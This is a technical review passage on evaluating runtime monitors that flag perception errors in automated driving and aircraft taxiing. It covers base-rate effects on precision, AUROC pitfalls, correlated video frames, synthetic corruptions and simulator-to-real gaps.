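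An alternative is to label only the first violation in each run and check whether an alarm came within a set period before it. This also avoids crediting the monitor for alarms that result from an error it failed to predict. A large error can steer the vehicle to a position that never occurred in training, where every image looks novel, so the monitor scores well on the later frames. However, each run supplies at most one violation, so a precise result takes many more runs. Engineers also have to choose the warning period and decide how to count false alarms, for example per hour of driving.

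A sequence of perception errors can be dangerous even when no single frame is. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, gives the example of a car that repeatedly mislocates an oncoming vehicle, misjudges its speed and makes a hazardous left turn. Because the perception component works on single frames, the safety argument needs a formula that bounds the probability of the dangerous sequence using the probabilities of single-frame errors. Engineers can also label frames by whether the vehicle becomes unsafe, rather than by whether the estimate was wrong.

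### Recall, precision and the base rate

Once every frame has a label, a monitor with a fixed threshold produces four counts.

| | Violation | Error within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **No alarm** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The main rates are:

- recall = TP/(TP + FN), the share of violations that the monitor catches
- precision = TP/(TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right
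- false-alarm rate = FP/(FP + TN), the share of harmless frames that set off an alarm

A "positive" here is an alarm. In object detection, a true positive is a correctly drawn box, so papers on monitoring detectors often use "positive" in both senses.

A monitor with good recall and a low false-alarm rate can still have poor precision if violations are rare. Suppose a vehicle records 10,000 frames, of which 1% are violations, and its monitor has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor catches 95 of the 100 violations, but it also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless frames. Only 95 of its 590 alarms are correct, a precision of 16%. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm about every two seconds on average.

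In general, if a share π of frames are violations, r is the recall and a is the false-alarm rate,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision varies greatly with π:

| Share of violations | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A test set in which half the frames are violations would therefore overstate how often alarms are right on the road. To raise precision to 50% when 1% of frames are violations, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate below 1%. Accuracy, the share of all frames the monitor gets right, is even less informative, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be 99% accurate.

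Higher recall is not always worth the extra false alarms. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, tested monitors that reject unsafe landing spots for a drone. If a monitor rejects every candidate, the drone opens a parachute where it is, which may be over a road. On images with shifted pixels, the simplest monitor rejected 70% of unsafe spots and 14% of safe ones. The most cautious monitor rejected 82% and 27%, but improved the safety of the chosen landing spot less than half as much as the simplest one did. The cautious monitor still had a slightly higher F1 score, which averages precision and recall.

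### Measures without a fixed threshold

Researchers often want to compare scores before anyone has chosen a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, and plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC, the area under this curve, doesn't depend on the share of frames that are violations, as long as the score distributions for violations and for harmless frames stay the same.

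This independence is convenient for comparing test sets, but it can hide poor precision. If the scores in the base-rate example follow two normal distributions with equal spread, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.99 even though only 16% of its alarms are correct. AUROC also gives weight to thresholds that no one would use, such as those that raise an alarm on half of all harmless frames. Some researchers instead report the recall at the threshold that lets 95% of harmless frames pass.

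The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the share of violations. If 1% of frames are violations, a score that ranks frames at random has a precision of about 1% at any threshold, so its area is about 0.01. An area of 0.3 would be far better than chance on that test set, but no better than chance on one with 30% violations.

Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve over AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes this widespread advice, arguing that the precision-recall area is not generally superior and can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. For a runway monitor, it could favour better detection at dawn, when violations are frequent, over better detection at noon. Neither area can replace the recall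 and false-alarm rate at the threshold the vehicle will use.

Rank correlation avoids choosing a bound as well as a threshold. Engineers rank n frames by the size of their error and again by their score. If dᵢ is the difference between a frame's two ranks and there are no ties, Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The rank correlation coefficient is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the six-frame example, monitor A has a coefficient of 0.83 and monitor B has 0.14, even though B is the better monitor for a 2 m bound. Most frames from a good network have small errors, so the coefficient mainly measures whether the score is higher for an error of 5 cm than for one of 3 cm, a difference that hardly matters for safety.

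The curve of remaining error also needs no bound. Engineers remove the highest-scoring frames step by step and compute the mean error of the rest. The six frames give these results in metres:

| Frames removed | Monitor A | Monitor B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Monitor B is better if the vehicle can do without only one frame in six, and monitor A is better if it can do without half. But the mean error can hide a dangerous frame, such as the one with an error of 1.6 m that remains after monitor B removes three frames. For a safety proof, the share of violations among the remaining frames is more relevant than their mean error.

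Research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, uses the same idea. It measures coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk, the average loss on those inputs. Guerin and colleagues object that these measures leave out the harm a wrong rejection can do, as when a drone rejects its only safe landing spot.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

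Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that count both the benefits and the costs of a monitor. They start with two returns for each frame. The safety return S is high if the system stays safe after the frame, and the mission return M is high if the system makes progress with its task. Let f be the network alone, (f, m) the network with a monitor, and f* a perfect network. Over n test frames,

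Safety Gain: SG = (1/n) Σ [S(f, m; xᵢ) − S(f; xᵢ)]

Residual Hazard: RH = (1/n) Σ [S(f*; xᵢ) − S(f, m; xᵢ)]

Availability Cost: AC = (1/n) Σ [M(f; xᵢ) − M(f, m; xᵢ)]

Safety Gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is what remains, and Availability Cost is the progress lost to alarms.

In the simplest version, S is 0 for a missed violation and 1 otherwise, while M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The formulas then reduce to

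SG = TP/n, RH = FN/n, AC = FP/n

The base-rate example has a Safety Gain of 0.0095, a Residual Hazard of 0.0005 and an Availability Cost of 0.0495. Since SG + RH is the share of violations, the usual rates are easy to recover:

recall = SG/(SG + RH)

precision = SG/(SG + AC)

false-alarm rate = AC/(1 − SG − RH)

An experiment by Guerin and colleagues illustrates why this conversion is worth doing. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 and built two monitors, one from the classifier's features and one from the features of a separate autoencoder. They set each threshold to reject 30% of the training images, then tested the monitors on images that included some with altered brightness. The first three columns below are their results with error labels, and the rates follow from them.

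| Source of features | SG | RH | AC | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The classifier-based monitor had half the Availability Cost of the autoencoder-based monitor, but it did no better than random alarms at the same rate, because it flagged 23% of the wrong predictions and 23% of the correct ones. The autoencoder-based monitor was only moderately better than chance. With novelty labels, it had a much higher Safety Gain than the classifier-based monitor because it was better at detecting changes in brightness.

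The simplest version assumes that every alarm prevents harm and that all violations are equally serious, so an error of 1.1 m counts the same as one of 5 m. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign is much worse than confusing two similar speed limits. Engineers can assign different returns to different errors, but they need a safety analysis to justify the values.

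### Why video frames are not independent

Standard confidence intervals for these measures assume independent frames. But consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so the network's errors and the monitor's scores tend to be similar across them. A hundred frames of one runway crossing therefore provide much less information than one frame from each of a hundred crossings.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If ρₖ is the correlation between measurements k frames apart, then for a long recording

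n_eff = n/τ, where τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring frames and falls by 10% with each further frame. Then τ is 19, and 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. The correct confidence interval for an average is √19 ≈ 4.4 times as wide as the standard formula gives. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) describes the same problem in fluid simulations, where correlated data make intervals too narrow and can lead to premature conclusions.

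The size of the effect varies between recordings. *Does Anchor Selection Matter in 4D Gaussian Streaming?* (Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi, 2026) measured the quality of rendered video and found that τ was about 6 frames in one scene and 47 in another that changed more slowly. Perception errors may behave differently, but a τ of 47 would make 10,000 frames equivalent to about 213 independent ones. The margin given by Li and colleagues' formula would then grow from 1.5 percentage points to about 10.

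Rare violations make the problem worse. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of 100 violating frames. If the frames were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 89% to 98%. But if the 100 frames come from five episodes, the test has only five nearly independent cases. Even if the monitor raised an alarm in all five, the interval for the share of episodes it detects would run from 48% to 100%.

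Claims that violations are rare need similar caution. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) uses exact binomial intervals to calculate how many samples engineers would need to show that a perception system fails less than once in 1,000 times. If the samples are independent, 2,995 frames without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence. At ten frames a second, that is five minutes of driving, which can't establish a failure rate for a road vehicle.

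One remedy is the moving-block bootstrap. Engineers repeatedly draw blocks of consecutive frames at random, join them into artificial recordings of the original length and recompute the measure each time. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. The blocks must be longer than the correlation between frames lasts, so Dahal and colleagues used blocks of 15 frames for the first scene and 50 for the second. To compare two methods, they resampled the same frames for both.

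Blocks from one drive still share the same road, weather and camera. If a test has many separate recordings, engineers can resample whole recordings instead. Maheshwari (2026), in *Prediction or Persistence?*, did this for 27,000 trials taken from 704 household videos, which made the confidence intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. The largest increase is equivalent to losing more than three quarters of the trials. Dario and colleagues' 2,212 synthetic landing images cover 79 runways, so the natural unit to resample would be the runway. They already split their training and validation data by runway because images of the same runway are too similar.

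## Corruptions and simulator shifts as test data

Testing a monitor requires frames on which the network makes large errors, and a good network makes few large errors on ordinary test images. Researchers therefore usually create difficult frames by altering existing images or rendering new ones in a simulator. The true state is known with both methods. But the researchers also control how unusual the frames look and how often the network fails on them, and these choices can determine whether a novelty score seems to predict error.

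### Synthetic corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined a widely used set of alterations. They wrote 15 algorithms, each with five levels of severity, and applied them to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The algorithms fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause
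- blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness
- digital effects: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, which stretches or contracts small regions

Each algorithm changes only the pixels, so the camera's position and the recorded label stay the same. Dario and colleagues, for example, applied five of these corruptions at three severities to their 2,212 landing images, producing 33,180 new images, each with the aircraft's original position and attitude.

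In classification, a heavy corruption can make the label doubtful. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog. Position labels are safer, because an aircraft that was 2 m left of the centreline was still there even if the corruption turns the image completely white. The elastic transformation is an exception because it can move the painted centreline within the image, so that the recorded position no longer matches what the image shows.

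The severity of the corruptions matters a great deal. An earlier version of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), describes its corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". Dario and colleagues' runway detector made mistakes on 20% of the original images, 24% of those with light fog and 82% of those with heavy noise. Guérin and colleagues used AugLy, an image-editing library, to brighten, blur and pixelate images at one strength each. Their brightness factor of 3 made one network wrong on nearly half of the images.

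These corruptions are also simpler than real conditions. The benchmark's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over a photograph. The photographs have no depth data, so the pattern can't thicken with distance as real fog does when it hides the far end of a runway before the near markings. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) notes that natural shifts generally change many attributes of an image at once. At dusk, for instance, the light dims, the colours change and the camera's noise increases. Some newer test sets combine corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes one that applies them in pairs and varies their strength gradually.

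Saving the corrupted images can introduce a further difference from the originals. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored their corrupted ImageNet pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so all of them also contain compression artefacts. A score as sensitive to compression as Bomatter and colleagues' test could separate these pictures from the originals without detecting the intended corruption. Researchers can avoid this by saving the clean images in the same way.

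### Simulated weather and light

In a simulator, engineers choose the state before they render the image. They can therefore place an aircraft at the same point on a runway at noon and at dusk, changing only the light, and compare the network's errors on the two frames.

Fremont and colleagues used X-Plane this way to explain why TaxiNet steered well at noon but often badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, when the runway was still bright. They noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. They then repeated the test with shadows switched off in the simulator, which would have been hard to do with an image-editing tool, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

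A simulator's settings do not always match what appears in the camera images. Fremont and colleagues found that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25%, so a test at 10% would have counted as rainy although the images were dry. Other conditions may be visible but harmless. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) tested a taxiing controller under four cloud conditions, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline. The paper warns that this test is not enough, because real taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint.

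To test SelfOracle, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues added a day-night cycle, rain, snow and fog to the Udacity driving simulator. The light and the weather each completed a cycle every 60 seconds, so the car met the same stretch of road in different conditions. The driving network outputs a steering angle, and no single angle is correct for a given image, so the simulator recorded collisions and road departures instead of perception errors. It put the car back on the road after each one.

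Researchers can also change the content of a scene. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) uses images from CARLA, another driving simulator, with objects placed along the route to trick the car into unsafe decisions. It reports that a vision model sometimes described ordinary simulated stop signs as "images of stop signs". Simulated images in general may therefore be novel to a model trained on real photographs. A monitor fitted to real images could then raise an alarm on every simulated frame, including those meant to be normal.

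### How the mix of frames decides the result

Severe corruption makes images look more novel and increases the network's errors. A score can therefore appear to predict error when it only detects the corruption.

Suppose a test has 1,000 clear frames, 20 of them violations, and 1,000 frames in heavy fog, 800 of them violations. A novelty score ranks every foggy frame above every clear one but is unrelated to the error within each group. To find the AUROC, we compare the score of each of the 820 violations with that of each of the 1,180 harmless frames.

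| Violation | Harmless frame | Pairs | Violation scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy | Clear | 784,000 | 100% |
| Foggy | Foggy | 160,000 | 50% |
| Clear | Clear | 19,600 | 50% |
| Clear | Foggy | 4,000 | 0% |

AUROC = (784,000 + 80,000 + 9,800) / 967,600 ≈ 0.90

The AUROC is 0.90 for the pooled frames but 0.5, no better than chance, within both the clear and foggy groups. The score can't identify which 200 foggy frames the network reads accurately or which clear frames are violations. A binary label of "fog" or "clear" would have the same AUROC of 0.90.

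In general, let r be the share of violations that are foggy and a the share of harmless frames that are foggy. For a score like this one,

AUROC = (1 + r − a) / 2

The researchers can therefore change the result by choosing the thickness of the fog. If the clear frames stay the same, the formula gives:

| Violations among the 1,000 foggy frames | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.59 |
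| 200 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.81 |
| 800 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The score separates fog from clear weather perfectly in every row. A monitor that flags every foggy frame raises 960 false alarms in mild fog that causes 40 violations, and none in fog so thick that the network always fails.

Pooling can also make a good score look bad. Suppose a score ranks violations perfectly within each of two conditions, but a harmless increase in brightness raises every score in the second condition above every score in the first. If each condition has 20 violations among 1,000 frames, the pooled AUROC is only 0.75. An engineer could fix this monitor by using a separate threshold for each condition, but couldn't tell that from the pooled figure alone.

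The pooled AUROC is still correct for the mix of conditions tested. The score would be useful to a vehicle that met clear weather and heavy fog equally often and had no other way to detect fog. But researchers usually choose the mix for convenience, and few vehicles spend half their time in heavy fog. If a vehicle with the violation rates in the first example spends 1% of its time in heavy fog, about 71% of its violations occur in clear weather, where the score is no better than chance.

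### Testing within conditions and on new runways

The simplest remedy is to report results separately for each condition and severity, including unaltered frames as a condition to show whether the monitor can catch ordinary in-distribution errors. If researchers want a single figure, they can compute the AUROC only from pairs of frames in the same condition, which gives 0.5 for the foggy example. Each condition must contain both violations and harmless frames. Reporting the counts also helps, because a condition with only three violations will give a very uncertain result.

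Averages over a whole corruption suite can hide large differences between corruptions. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) ranked thousands of small network designs by their accuracy under different corruptions and found the rankings mostly uncorrelated, so a design that handles noise well may do badly in fog. Novelty scores that depend on a network's features may well vary similarly, and their average would then depend on how many noise and fog corruptions the suite contains.

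Researchers also need to keep the test corruptions out of the monitor's development. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for tuning, one for each family. One of these, spatter, imitates rain or mud on the lens. Developers can use the four to choose the layer and the threshold, and then test on the other 15.

Whether a test condition is new depends on the network's training. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) trained a version of TaxiNet on 40,000 simulated images of a single runway and altered their brightness, contrast and blur during training. A brightened or blurred test image would not be very novel to that network, but an image of any other runway would be.

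A test should also use runways or routes that did not appear in training. Otherwise its clean frames are near-copies of the training frames and get unusually low novelty scores, which makes corrupted frames look easier to detect. On a new runway, even clean frames may set off alarms. Dario and colleagues trained on 22 runways, validated on 5 others and tested on 79 more. SelfOracle was trained and tested on the same three simulated tracks, so its results apply to new weather on known roads, and its false-alarm rate could be higher on a new road.

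### From simulated to real cameras

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested whether failures in a simulator also occur on a real vehicle. They drove a 1:16 scale car around an 11 m track and built a simulated copy of both. For each of three network designs, they trained one network on simulated images and another on real ones. They then applied 19 corruptions (the original 15 and the four extra ones) at five severities to the camera images as the car drove, for a total of 285 laps in simulation and 285 on the real track. The table shows how many laps the car completed without leaving the track.

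| Type of corruption | Laps | Completed in simulation | Completed by the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close, but the individual laps agree less well. The outcome was equally severe in both settings for 58% of the laps, worse on the real car for 27%, and worse in the simulator for 15%. Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation were much more harmful on the real car, perhaps because its images already varied with the light in the room. A monitor that flagged these changes would therefore probably raise more false alarms in the simulator than on the real car.

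Stocco and colleagues also computed a runtime uncertainty score. They ran each network several times on the same image with randomly chosen units switched off and measured the variance of the steering angles. In normal driving, this variance was higher on the real car than in the simulator for all three designs, so a threshold chosen in the simulator would probably raise too many false alarms on the real car.

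The ranking of tests carried over better. The simulated car completed 86 laps with altered images, and the real car failed 25 of the matching laps. Selecting the laps with above-median uncertainty in the simulator would have caught 21 of those 25 failures (84% recall), but it would also have flagged 21 of the 61 laps that the real car completed (a 34% false-alarm rate). However, these laps mix types and strengths of alteration, so the uncertainty may simply have been higher when the alteration was stronger. The figures also describe whole laps, so they don't show whether the score could pick out individual bad frames.

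Real weather can differ even more from its synthetic version. In *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a camera-based car detector on clear images and tested it in real and synthetic bad weather. It scored 8 out of 100 in real fog, and between 23 and 31 on clear images with fog added by three tools. The real images show different roads and traffic, which may explain part of the gap. However, two of the three tools made strong light harder for the detector than it was in reality. If synthetic fog causes fewer errors than real fog, a monitor that flags all fog will have worse precision in a test on synthetic fog than on the road.

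To get a reference position for the real car, Stocco and colleagues trained a network to estimate position from simulated images for which they knew the car's position. They first used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to make these images look like photographs from the real car's camera. On real images that they had labelled by hand, the position network's average error was 2.3 cm, or 4% of the track's width. Because the reference also comes from a vision network, it may fail on the same frames as the network under test.

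Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem with a motion-capture system that tracked reflective markers on the car 100 times a second. They compared full simulation, a real car given simulated images, a real car with virtual objects added to its camera images, and ordinary real driving. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in its mechanics, and the tests with added virtual objects came closest to real driving. This suggests that real camera images matter more than a real car for testing a novelty score. The virtual objects could still distort the results if the score reacts to how the simulator draws them.

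Image translation and other generative methods are now common in driving tests. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulation and reality. They warn that including real-world content in a simulated test does not establish that the real vehicle would have had the same pass or fail result. Translation creates a further problem for novelty scores, because the network learns to make its output resemble real photographs. If those photographs are also the monitor's training images, translation may remove the novelty that the test was meant to include. It may also add irrelevant artefacts that raise the score, or shift the centreline so that the simulator's true state no longer matches the image.

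## Evidence from image benchmarks

Most of the evidence on whether novelty predicts error comes from image classifiers, because their errors are easy to count. It shows that even perfect novelty detection would miss some errors, and that the score that best detects novelty is often not the best at detecting errors. Far fewer experiments test networks that estimate a quantity, as TaxiNet does.

### What a perfect novelty detector misses

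Guérin and colleagues used three collections of small images as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each collection with nine novel sets. Three sets contained classes absent from the familiar data, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes computed to make a network fail. They tested each of the 27 pairings on two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

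The team knew which images were novel, so they first simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every novel image and accepts every familiar one. They then measured its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it caught. With new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in most scenarios the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for altered images and attacks. Precision was always 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other two kinds of novelty, because the network still classified many of those images correctly.

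The CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell as Guérin and colleagues brightened its test images shows where these numbers come from. It misclassifies 630 of the 10,000 original images, and a perfect novelty detector accepts all 630. Suppose the test adds 10,000 novel images:

| Novel images | Errors on them | Recall of all errors | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 2 | 1,960 | 76% | 20% |
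| Brightness × 3 | 4,480 | 88% | 45% |
| Brightness × 4 | 6,210 | 91% | 62% |
| New classes | 10,000 | 94% | 100% |

The detector separates novel from familiar images perfectly in every row. Its recall of errors rises only because the novel images cause more errors, while the number it misses stays at 630.

These tests also contain a far larger share of images from new classes than a deployed system would normally receive. If only 1% of 10,000 images came from new classes, the network would make 100 errors on them and about 624 on the familiar images. The perfect detector would then catch 14% of the errors.

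### Catching errors on familiar images

On familiar images, real out-of-distribution scores can predict errors better than a perfect detector, because they vary among those images and may be higher where the network is wrong. The activation-pattern monitor of Cheng and colleagues caught errors on both handwritten digits and traffic signs. Its most tolerant setting flagged 4.58% of the traffic-sign validation images. The network had misclassified 54.54% of those, compared with 3.27% overall.

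That result rests on very few images. The team built this monitor for the stop sign only, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. All the percentages they report match a set of 240 images, which gives these counts:

| Neurons allowed to differ from a recorded pattern | Images flagged | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 |

The 54.54% is therefore 6 errors out of 11 flagged images, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 83%. There were at least eight errors in total, so the monitor caught at most three quarters of them at that setting. Cheng and colleagues used validation images to choose the tolerance, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Still, the error rate was far higher among the flagged images than among the rest, even though all the images came from the familiar distribution.

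Guérin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, these images lay well outside the clusters of correctly classified ones. Leaving them out when building a box monitor raised its average recall of errors over the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding, though a statistical test detected a slight loss. The gain in recall was consistent but small compared with the variation between scenarios, which had a standard deviation of almost 0.2.

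### The best score depends on the labels

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, boxes, the energy score, the softmax score (the probability a classifier gives its chosen class), and versions of the last two that first clip unusually large activations. They set each adjustable threshold to maximize the F1 score on the test data, which an engineer could not do in advance. The ranking changed when they used error labels instead of novelty labels. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall of errors but did not stand out at detecting novelty. The benefit of clipping was also easier to see with error labels.

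*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) suggests one reason for such differences. It tested nine detectors on 13 architectures and found that newer detectors outperformed the softmax score on earlier benchmarks mainly by accepting more of the familiar images that the network had misclassified. This improves results on a novelty benchmark, where every familiar image should be accepted, but it makes a safety monitor miss more of the network's errors on those images.

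The largest comparison based on errors is by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They trained classifiers on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue, and tested them on several kinds of shift. Some were the synthetic corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Others were new varieties of a known class, such as a kind of ape absent from training, or new classes.

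Their measure is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds from accepting everything to accepting almost nothing. Unlike AUROC, it counts any improvement a monitor makes to the classifier's own accuracy. A training method that makes a classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which can raise the AUROC even though the monitor accepts more misclassified images.

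The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Lower values are better. Values can be compared within a row but not directly between rows, because the rows contain different shares of difficult images.

| Test images | Softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
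| New varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Across all six datasets, softmax scores were the best or close to the best except on new classes. The Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes, but worse on every shift in which the correct class was still one the classifier could choose. No method that Jaeger and colleagues took from the literature beat softmax scores across the whole range of tests.

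Some earlier comparisons probably understated how well the softmax score performs because of a rounding error. A classifier can assign a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and those images can no longer be ranked against each other. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this affected 82% of CIFAR-10 test images for the vision transformer. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

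In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) compared five scores on ImageNet using several networks. They treated an image as one that should be rejected only if the network being tested misclassified it. The softmax score was generally best at detecting errors on familiar images and under covariate shift, but no score was consistently best for new classes.

They also show why rejecting all shifted images is a poor goal. They set the softmax threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet test images, then applied it to four shifted sets. They tested a standard ResNet-50 and CLIP, which had learned from a large and varied collection of captioned images.

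| Image set | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Other artistic styles | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Photographs chosen because a network misclassified them | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

CLIP classified many more of the images in other artistic styles correctly, and its monitor also accepted more of them. Those extra acceptances would count as failures on a novelty benchmark, even though CLIP classified many of the images correctly. Both rates rose further with larger versions of CLIP. The largest classified 87.7% of the images correctly, and its monitor accepted 96.1%.

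The softmax score performed best in the comparison, but it is far from a reliable monitor. With ResNet-50, it accepted 65.7% of the sketches, but the network classified only 24.1% of all the sketches correctly, so at least 63% of the accepted sketches were misclassified. In the last row, it accepted four fifths of a set that the network always misclassified. That set is an extreme case because its creators looked for confident errors, but the photographs are natural.

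Averly and Chao found that the errors of more accurate networks were usually easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, which was more accurate but whose errors were harder to detect. They also set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified familiar images instead of 95% of all familiar images. This stricter threshold rejected more images of new classes with every score, and most of the extra familiar images it rejected were misclassified.

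More recent work has not found a score that performs best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, again found that simple probability scores were best at detecting misclassified images. For convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the novel images became less like the training data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector built on models that link images and text changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), on networks with several types of input, cites recent evidence that methods tuned to detect novelty are generally worse at detecting failures.

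To help choose a score, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly each network's training features clustered by class and used those measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable scores. They trained the predictor on one architecture and tested it on another. Compared with always using the best single score, it reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80%. It needed no novel images to make predictions for the new network, but its measurements depend on classes, so it would not apply directly to TaxiNet.

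### How well the scores detect novelty

These comparisons test novelty scores on a task many were not designed for. But classifier-based scores also have trouble detecting novelty itself, as Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network gave dogs much the same features as cats (feature collapse). The score therefore misses most of the network's errors on dogs at any useful threshold.

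The team trained a simple classifier on examples of both familiar and novel images to measure how much of the problem lies in the features. A real monitor has no examples of novel images, so this classifier gives a rough upper limit for feature scores. It could not fully separate ordinary ImageNet images from similar photographs of new classes, and even with the largest network tested, its AUROC was more than 5% below the maximum. Much of the remaining gap came from features that were irrelevant to the difference. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but these combinations differed between novel datasets and so could not be chosen in advance.

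Scores based on the classifier's output were instead poor at separating ambiguous familiar images from novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so the network is uncertain about the label even though the image is familiar. The AUROC for separating these photographs from new classes was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of novel ones on average.

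Li and colleagues conclude that feature scores measure whether an image's features are unusual and that output scores measure whether the network is unsure of the label. Neither is the same as novelty. Uncertainty about the label is still useful to an error monitor, because it is highest near the boundary between two classes, where a classifier makes many of its mistakes. This helps explain why the softmax score does so well when researchers use error labels.

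In the same study, outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a set of novel images, improved the detection of most new classes but reduced the network's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. A vehicle using such a network would be better at flagging new kinds of objects but would make more errors in fog or at dusk.

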